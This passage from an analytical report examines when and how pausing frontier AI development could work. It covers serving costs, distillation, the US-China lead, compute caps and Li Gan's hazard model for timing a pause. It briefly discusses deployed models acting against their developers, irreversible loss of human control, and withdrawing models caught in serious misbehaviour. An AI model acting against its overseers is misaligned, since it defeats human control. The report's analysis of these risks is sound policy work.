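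A ban on large training runs would not cover this kind of training unless it set a separate limit for existing models. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps in a computation) and limit further training of existing models to a tenth of that, 10^23 FLOP. The lower limit is about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

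Even so, repeated small updates could add up. Chan and colleagues mention them as a possible way for automated researchers to avoid waiting for long training runs, which can take three months or more. They say it is unclear how far this can go. A limit on each run is therefore weaker than a limit on the total further training a model may receive. Stopping all capability research, or giving every chip to customers, would prevent these updates inside the companies covered.

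### Cheaper serving

Engineers can cut the cost of running a model for users by processing many requests together, storing the weights with less precision, or writing faster code for a particular chip. These changes let the same chips run more copies of the model, but they don't make it smarter.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most recent estimate of how quickly costs fall. The cost of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If that trend held for the first six months of a pause, the cost of running a copy of an equally capable model would fall by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13). A company whose budget pays for 100,000 copies on the day the pause starts could then run 360,000. If it instead kept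 100,000 copies and let each work 3.6 times as long, MIRI's exchange rate would make that worth about 2.5 times as much training compute.

The actual gain during a pause would be smaller, mainly because much of the trend comes from new models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents. The cost fell 725-fold because OpenAI had trained another model, not because anyone had made o3 that much cheaper to run. A pause might have prevented that training.

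How much of the fall in inference costs a pause would stop depends on whether companies can still train small models. A ban on only large training runs would let them train small models to imitate large ones, which is a common way to make a given ability cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle overall, so the real fall in cost is somewhat smaller than the measured one. An all-inference rule would also stop companies from training small models, and the remaining savings would come from better serving software and better chips.

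Prices can also fall for commercial reasons. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that competition lowers prices only until they reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue longer. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, adds that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, and suspects that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses. Neither effect helps a company that runs its own models for its own research. Estimates also vary widely with the benchmark and method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

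Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, which complicates the use of 3.6 as an upper bound. A halted frontier model would be at the early, fast stage, and at the initial rate the cost would fall almost ninefold in six months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for new abilities before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, much of the early drop would come from shrinking profit margins or newer models. Still, 3.6 is a safer bound for older abilities than for the newest ones.

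New chips would lower costs further unless the pause also stopped deliveries. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Most of that growth comes from buying more and faster chips. The rest, a factor of about 1.8 a year or 1.3 in six months, comes from hardware better suited to inference, for instance because it has better memory.

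### Data for the next model

AI companies increasingly train models on output that models produce. A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, software checks which attempts succeeded, and the company uses the successful ones as training data. Chan and colleagues expect such data to matter more, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. A company that expected a pause could stockpile this data in advance, and keep adding to it if the pause banned only large training runs.

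The AI Futures Project does not estimate how large such a stockpile could be, but a rough calculation suggests it could be substantial. If the industry's capacity for running agents had always grown 4.6-fold a year, about eight months at its present level would produce as much output as all earlier years combined. Only a small part of that output would be useful for training, and a successor trained on a halted model's output may gain little beyond what the halted model had already learned. But a company could choose hard problems with checkable answers and use a lot of computing power on each one.

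Improving a harness can also produce training data, because the search for a better harness records in detail where the model failed and which attempts worked. *CoTrace* (2026) notes that research on improving harnesses around fixed models has not examined how useful these records are for training. Its method alternates harness search with training, so that each updated model fails in new ways for the next search to fix. A company that spent a pause improving its harness could therefore finish with both a better product and a set of graded examples for its next training run.

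The AI Futures Project wants companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, but these promises would leave several gaps. They would not cover data that a company generated for itself before the pause. A company could also read its customers' records, without training on them, to find out where its agents fail and then fix the harness. Outside firms could give data away, or use AI to write practice problems and the code that scores them, which a company could buy as ordinary software. An expert hired to write examples by hand may use AI instead, which is hard for the buyer to detect.

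A more basic problem is that a promise not to train on certain data would matter mainly after an all-inference pause ends, since a company cannot train on anything during one. The promise would have to stay in force after the pause, or companies would have to delete the records. Data made in advance would also be easier to control if the rule applied from the day a government announced the pause, before companies could stockpile it. The auditors the AI Futures Project wants inside each company could check training data against that date, but they would need honest records of when and how the company made each dataset.

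### When the deployed model is a capable researcher

A late pause differs from an early one most in what customers can do with the halted model. If it is good at AI research, anyone with access can use it for that. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research at an expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Under an all-inference rule, the developer would rent all of that capacity to outsiders, some of whom would be trying to build better models. These outsiders would still need chips for experiments, and most have far fewer than a frontier company, so the compute shortage that limits research during a pause would limit them too.

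In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research. So outsiders would gain less from a pause that started now than from one that started well into the takeoff period.

Scher and colleagues use this point to argue against waiting. Their treaty mainly restricts training. They write that if an AI that could largely automate AI development already existed, governments would also have to control inference, because the AI could find more efficient algorithms that made up for the limits on hardware. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive. A provider might have to inspect its customers' requests and refuse those that amount to AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise such work inside an AI company, where they have full access. Recognising it would be harder across millions of customers, many of whom train small models for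 harmless purposes.

AI models that can do research would also weaken the usual way to enforce a research ban. Scher and colleagues think governments could verify such a ban partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. If others can rent a model with those skills, governments will have many more people to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban but leaves open which research it should prohibit, so negotiators would have to decide whether it covers an outsider's AI-assisted experiments.

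A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights once people have downloaded them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many of these are public, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them and propose only to prevent large modifications. The halts in the table all restrict what AI companies do, and none would affect someone running a downloaded model at home.

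Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best public models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still held when a pause began at Automated Coder, people would already have private copies of models about as good as the best from a year earlier, and could improve them with better harnesses and longer runs. But a year is a large gap when AI is improving quickly, and one graphics chip runs few copies, so these models would be much less useful for research than the ones the companies had halted.

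Larger private setups would matter more. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in around a week. That is the largest run the treaty would allow without approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10^23 FLOP today would take only 10^22 FLOP in a little over two years, and sooner if capable AI researchers sped up the search for better algorithms.

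## How ideas and methods spread during a halt

When a leading developer halts, others can keep learning from it by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers or stealing its weights. This spread, called diffusion, affects how long one country can stop before another catches up. It also weakens any limit on training compute, because anyone who learns a better method can train a stronger model within the same limit.

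### How knowledge leaves a halted company

Published research is the easiest channel to document. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 improvements listed for its model, and Barnett thinks even that share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The papers behind the other 12 would remain available during a halt. But the catalogue leaves out whatever companies keep secret, which is the knowledge a leading developer would most want to protect during a halt.

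Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires only access to the stronger model. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls, so it had reason to stress the point. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also described the practice as broadening and warned that it could undercut US limits on chip sales.

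How much distillation continues during a pause depends on the type of pause. Under an all-inference rule, the leader sells more access to its best released model, so rivals have more chances to distill it. They can't distill a model that the leader keeps for internal use. Once a model stops improving, rivals eventually have little more to gain from distilling it.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights, whether published or stolen, gets the whole model at once. The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from having security that could withstand attacks by a determined state. It suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead in superhuman AI than racing would, because China might otherwise steal the strongest models soon after US companies build them.

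Knowledge also spreads when researchers move. A halt on capability research would give those who want to continue a reason to leave, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that some could move to countries that are hard to monitor. There is much less public evidence on theft and staff moves than on distillation, partly because a successful theft may never come to light.

### The US lead over China

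Epoch AI finds that US companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January.

More recent comparisons differ on whether the gap is closing. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference in scores between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. But in December, 祁's commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have US models pulled ahead again?", 2026) cited a much wider gap on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,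 scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

Much of the change comes from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October, when it added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new version shows differences that older benchmarks did not. The new version is probably the more relevant comparison for a late pause, since a follower needs models that can do research and engineering. But neither a percentage nor an index score can be converted directly into months.

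A lead measured in months doesn't show how long a halted leader would stay ahead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes asking instead how the gap would change if US companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of US models in research. A US halt would affect these sources differently. For example, distillation would run out of new material, while smuggled chips would keep working.

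### Gan's follower equation

The economist Li Gan has built a model around a similar split. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, places a leader and a follower on a capability index that runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's capability B grows at the rate

dB/dt = a × g × p + δ × (F − B)

The product a × g × p is the follower's own research:

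- a is its research speed on the day the pause starts, measured as if it had already reached Automated Coder.
- g is the growth in its research capacity since that day. In Gan's calibration compute doubles every six months, but research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so g doubles every year.
- p is the help the follower gets from its own AI, which rises tenfold between the two milestones.

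The rest is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fixed fraction δ (about 10.6%) of the gap between its capability and the leader's capability, F, each month. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

On the day of the halt, the leader is at 0 and the follower, six months behind, is at about −0.058. Diffusion adds 0.106 × 0.058, or about 0.0062, to the follower's capability per month. The follower's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

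That progress slows as the follower approaches the halted leader. Once it has closed half the gap, there is half as much left to learn, so diffusion adds half as much per month. Near the leader's level, it has almost nothing left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research on the day of the halt. For a six-month lead, a u of 3.9 and a δ of 13.3% a month give 12 months. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the second half. In Gan's full model δ is lower, because the follower's own research speeds up during the halt.

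The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption of the model. The AI Futures Project judged that the US lead is about 4 to 8 months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up with a halted United States, because so much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. Based on these judgements, Gan assumed a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. He added the project's illustrative 18-month takeoff period, then solved for the diffusion rate and research speed that fit all three. The 81% share is calculated from those inputs, and nobody has measured it. In the constant-speed version of the model, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

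Gan also calculates catch-up times under other assumptions, again for a follower six months behind when the pause starts.

| Assumption | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12 months |
| Same initial speed, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months |
| Same initial speed, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months |
| Same initial speed, none from diffusion | 6 months |
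| Baseline, then growth in the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Baseline, then the follower's own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Baseline, then the diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

A halt cuts off a follower's supply of new ideas from the leader, which helps the leader only if the follower can't replace them. A follower that depends heavily on the leader takes longer to catch up, but the halt barely slows one that reaches the same speed through its own research.

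Scher and colleagues are less optimistic than the AI Futures Project. They write that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause, which matches the result of Gan's model with no diffusion. They add that if the US and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Gan's baseline may also overstate diffusion. It implies that, at the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. If compute were the only difference between them, the follower would have less than 2% of the leader's research compute. That seems low for China, and a higher figure would shorten the catch-up time. Gan's smooth equation also leaves out theft, which could close the gap overnight. It leaves out the follower's ability to rent the leader's halted model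 for research too, but this would matter little at first, because by Gan's formula that model makes research only about 14% more productive than the follower's own model does. All these figures are for the start of a pause, and catch-up time shrinks as the follower's compute grows.

Recent US restrictions offer an early, imperfect test of how much China depends on the United States. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new limits on overseas data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation are delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese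 AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could reach nine months. These reports fit the view that Chinese companies rely heavily on US models and chips. But access to both was tightened at about the same time, so the delays don't show how much distillation matters by itself.

### How better methods wear out a compute cap

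An agreement between the leading countries would remove the danger of one overtaking the other while it is halted, but a limit on training compute would still weaken as methods improve. Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous model takes 100 times as much training compute as the law allows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about 3.5-fold a year. After one year the dangerous model takes 29 times the legal limit, after two years 8 times, and after three years a little over twice. The margin is gone after about 3.7 years:

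years = ln(100) / ln(3.5) ≈ 3.7

If methods improved 10-fold a year, as they might once AI does much of the research, the cap would last two years. Barnett's *The Closing Window* reports published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The cap would last about four years at the lowest rate and a little over one at the highest. At 3.5-fold a year, making the cap ten times lower would add only about 1.8 years.

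Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An invention of that size would shorten the useful life of the cap in the example by about 19 months.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to contain once it spreads, because a better method that becomes public weakens the compute cap everywhere. A government can lower the cap, but it then has to monitor smaller groups of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and says that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

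### Why the proposed treaty restricts research

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as compute mainly because of this erosion. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea", but they worry that steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and that sudden jumps might come with little warning. They also want the restrictions to cover methods other than deep learning, since a successful alternative might need far less compute and so bypass the cap.

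The ban would cover research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to hide training from inspectors. It would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. If a run used an unfamiliar algorithm, they could treat that as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

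Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A country that refuses to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research programmes, and would have trouble proving that it has none. Barnett still thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project unnoticed, but automated researchers would remove that obstacle. The ban would therefore be weakest in a late pause, when a cap on compute alone would probably lose its effect fastest.

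### Gains that appear only at large scale

Calculations of how long a cap lasts assume that a developer below the cap benefits fully from each year's progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed many of the main inventions from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these inventions improved efficiency less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for untested inventions still left the total below 100-fold.

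They argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. When they trained transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach modest performance and 29 times as much to reach better performance. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that an early transformer had about a 350-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they reconstruct.

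If future gains follow this pattern, a cap would slow progress. Developers below the cap could not fully benefit from ideas that work best in very large models, and they might not notice those ideas, which can look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments. The training compute of notable models also grew about fourfold a year, so part of what looks like yearly progress in algorithms may have come from using existing algorithms at larger scale. That part would stop if compute were frozen. If algorithms improved less than 100-fold in 11 years, the cap in the example would last more than 11 years instead of 3.7.

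But that slow rate applies to training runs of around 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's treaty would allow. The extrapolation to 2023 ends at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a developer working up to the treaty's limit could already use all the gains in the study. The cap would block only future gains that need larger runs, and nobody knows how many such gains there will be. The study also extrapolates a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters, and excludes the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible.

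Past inventions may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find under a cap on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models, but suggests that companies found algorithms suited to large models because they were expanding their compute. If compute were capped, they would have reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some advances don't depend on scale, and that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress.

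Barnett's catalogue of 36 improvements suggests that finding new methods has often taken little compute. A team limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Even the transformer, whose benefits grow greatly with scale, came from experiments totalling about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The catalogue understates the compute required, since it omits failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and it counts minor and major improvements equally. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a compute cap would stop people from discovering important methods.

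Discovering improvements is taking more computation, though. Barnett found that the computation used to discover each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP of experiments, and a limit on a team's total computation could then slow research. MIRI's treaty instead limits the size of each training run, so a team could still do that much computation in many smaller runs unless the research ban stopped it.

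## When a month of delay stops reducing risk

Rivals and better methods limit how long a pause can last, but a longer pause is worthwhile only if it makes catastrophe less likely. During a pause, safety researchers learn how to make later, stronger models less dangerous. Meanwhile the company keeps running its current model, which may also be dangerous. The window for useful alignment work (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) closes when the current model is so dangerous that each further month of waiting adds more risk than the research removes.

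In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the takeoff period lasts 18 months from the Automated Coder milestone, and a pause with ordinary safety effort reduces risk if it starts before about month 16. In late 2026 AI companies still depended on their human engineers, so the 18 months had not begun. The month-16 cutoff depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet, and some of them determine whether there is a cutoff at all.

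### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan uses the same capability index and growth assumptions as in his follower equation. A company gives half its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Over the 18 months, compute grows eightfold and the AI's own help grows tenfold, which makes research about 28 times faster (√8 × 10). The company therefore needs 15.1 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 2.9 months to cover the second.

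The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers. The step hazard, k, is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. During a pause, only the state hazard continues.

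Gan measures the stock of safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard of every later model. At the usual 5% share of compute, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which cuts the hazard of every later model by 8.3%.

Extra compute speeds up this learning less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching its deployed models, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If a company moves all its capability-research compute into safety, safety research gets 11 times as much compute, but learning is only 2.16 times as fast. If all the compute goes to serving customers, learning continues at half the usual rate.

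Hazard adds up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. The scenario's full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, or a total hazard of 1.386.

### The value of one month

Suppose the company pauses for a month and then resumes the path it would have followed anyway, at the same pace. The month has two effects:

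- Researchers add m to the stock of safety knowledge. That removes about a fraction m of the hazard still ahead, A, and so saves m × A.
- The company spends one more month with its current model, which adds w, the hazard of standing still.

The net saving is

v = mA − w

At Automated Coder, all of the hazard is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so v = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

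Twelve such months reduce total hazard by less than twelve times as much as one month does, because each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next to remove. In this case, they remove about as much as 7.5 months would if each removed 0.117. Total hazard falls by about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

That fall is an input to the model. Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project and solved for the safety productivity that connects them, which gives 0.086. The model adds an estimate of how the value of a month of delay changes afterwards. The table, which follows from Gan's equations, gives that value for three kinds of pause.

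| Pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Ordinary safety effort | Research compute moved to safety | All compute to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| Month 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 | 0.053 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 | −0.006 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | −0.060 | −0.154 |

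With ordinary safety effort, another month of delay starts to increase risk at month 15.9. Moving research compute into safety more than doubles the risk reduction from a month of delay at the start, but it postpones this point only to month 16.7. In an all-inference pause, delay stops reducing risk at month 14.8.

### Why the window closes so suddenly

The value of a month of ordinary pause falls slowly for most of the takeoff period. After a year, it is still three quarters of what it was at the start. Then capability rises quickly through the upper half of its range, and three quarters of the hazard at full speed occurs in the last three months.

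The value of a month of delay turns negative mainly because the current model has become so dangerous. At month 15.9, two thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead, so there is still a lot of risk to reduce. But a month of ordinary research removes only about 8% of that remaining hazard, and another month with the current model now adds just as much. By the end, the hazard from staying with the current model is about 250 times its starting value.

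A company that misjudges the date can therefore do a lot of harm. By the same equations, a 12-month pause with ordinary safety effort leaves a 52% chance of catastrophe if it starts at month 12, and 67% if it starts at month 15. A pause that starts at month 17 raises the chance from 75% to about 90%, because the company has a very dangerous model for a year.

In the model, carrying on at full speed from month 16 is also dangerous, with a remaining 60% chance of catastrophe within two months. Carrying on is the better choice at that point only because the model assumes that the danger ends once development reaches top-expert-dominating AI.

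### The case for waiting

Several writers recommend pausing close to the point where, by Gan's formula, delay stops reducing risk. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, calls one version the "surgical pause". Alignment researchers do better work when they have advanced AI to experiment on, so a six-month pause should come just before AI becomes dangerous. A pause should also last almost as long as the leaders' lead over less careful rivals. If those rivals are two years behind, the leaders can pause for slightly less than two years and stay ahead.

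Alexander concedes that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. Supporters of a surgical pause suggest being very cautious about both. *How to think about slowing AI* agrees about the timing, but for a different reason. If all the leading companies slow down too soon, they use up lead time they will need in "crunch time", the period just before the critical systems arrive.

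By 2026 the argument also covered using AI to do the research, as well as studying it. Tom Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help solve the relevant problems. The AI Futures Project also values time late in takeoff most, because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance and because going too fast is most dangerous then. It criticises a constant cap on research compute because most of the time this adds comes at fairly low capability levels. Even so, it is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by roughly Automated Coder, which is month 0 on Gan's clock.

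*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed case for a late pause. It considers only the interests of people alive today. Delay has a downside for them, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. In the paper's simplest model, people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a 1-in-1,400 chance each year after a successful launch. If launching today carried a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety work halved that risk every year, the best time to launch under the paper's formula would be just under four years from now, when the risk would be about 3.4%.

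A more elaborate version lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have the system itself, they can probe it, test oversight on it and use it to speed up their own work, which produces what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Progress is very fast for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. The best pause starts when the system exists and usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In many cases it is even better to reach AGI sooner to get the windfall, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a premature pause may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

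Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Gan comes from different assumptions about how the new model is used during the wait. Bostrom's developers hold it back from full deployment, so the main harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, about 0.002 a month (1 in 40 a year). Gan's hazard of standing still is close to that at month 0 but nearly 90 times higher at month 17, because his company keeps using the dangerous model.

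A company could choose Bostrom's option by withdrawing its newest model and going back to a much older one. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends that a company that catches its models in serious misbehaviour take them out of use until good safeguards exist. Gan's pauses don't include this option. If they did, a pause could reduce risk well after month 16, provided that nobody had stolen the model and researchers could study it safely in confinement. Gan's results for late pauses are therefore a better argument against leaving a dangerous model running than against stopping development.

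*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) objects to pauses altogether, because they do not maximise the time spent in the critical range of capabilities. Gan's figures suggest that pausing may be only slightly worse. In his scenario, a rule that spreads a year of delay over the whole takeoff period and reserves 25% of compute for safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. The best-timed 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety, cuts it by 55 points if the company resumes with all its accumulated chips.

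### When waiting wins in Gan's model

Gan tests the case for waiting by changing two assumptions: safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from early models may apply less well to later ones. He compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety, after which development resumes its original path.

| Safety productivity by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at month 0 | Chance with the best start |
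|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripled research productivity alone does not make waiting worthwhile. If knowledge lasts, a year of concentrated research at the start removes 89% of later hazard, which leaves little for more productive research to remove later. A company that waits also goes through the first months of takeoff without that protection.

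Assuming only that knowledge fades also makes little difference. The best start moves to month 2.1, which is only 0.03 percentage points better than starting at once. Together, the two assumptions favour waiting, because the company gets better research and loses less of it before the most dangerous models arrive. The best start moves to month 9.2, about halfway through the takeoff period.

Even in that case, the right timing lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points compared with starting at once. The fading of early knowledge adds about 15 points if the pause starts at month 0. Davidson's tenfold gain, much larger than the threefold gain in this test, would make waiting more attractive. But nobody will know for certain which month of takeoff it is. Starting nine months too early makes little difference here, while starting a few months too late can turn a large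 benefit into harm.

The case for waiting is stronger if takeoff is slow. With a 36-month takeoff and both assumptions in place, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, and starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points more than pausing immediately.

### When a risk limit has already been broken

A government might limit the risk in each month as well as the total risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% monthly cap on the existential risk from each company. Gan sets the limit at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies. At full speed, the companies exceed this limit at month 13.1.

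A pause that starts at month 14 is then too late by one standard and still useful by the other. It cannot undo the violation, but it still lowers the total chance of catastrophe. To keep the limit, a pause has to pass three checks:

- The hazard has stayed within the limit up to the day the pause starts.
- The halted model is itself within the limit.
- Researchers learn enough during the pause to keep every later model within the limit, and they do it before a rival catches up, which Gan takes to be 12 months.

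No 12-month pause like those in the last table passes all three at a limit of 0.0492. Even a pause that starts at Automated Coder would have to last 17.2 months under the baseline assumptions, or 35.5 months if productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades.

A looser monthly limit on risk can force a pause to begin later than the date that would minimise total risk. Under the assumptions that favour waiting, that date is month 9.2, but a limit of 0.15 a month allows a pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, research is still too weak and too much of the knowledge fades. If it starts later, the companies have already broken the limit. A limit of 0.30 a month allows any start from month 8.5 to month 16.7, which includes the best date. But these limits are hardly safe, since 0.15 a month means a 14% chance of catastrophe every month.

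Gan finds a way to keep the stricter limit. For a year, the company stops development and puts all its compute into safety research. Compute quadruples in that time, so the company can then follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could afford.

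The plan works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57%, no plan can keep the limit with only a year's delay. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how productive safety research is before promising both the limit and the one-year delay, and none exists in a form that fits the model.

### How much weight the dates can bear

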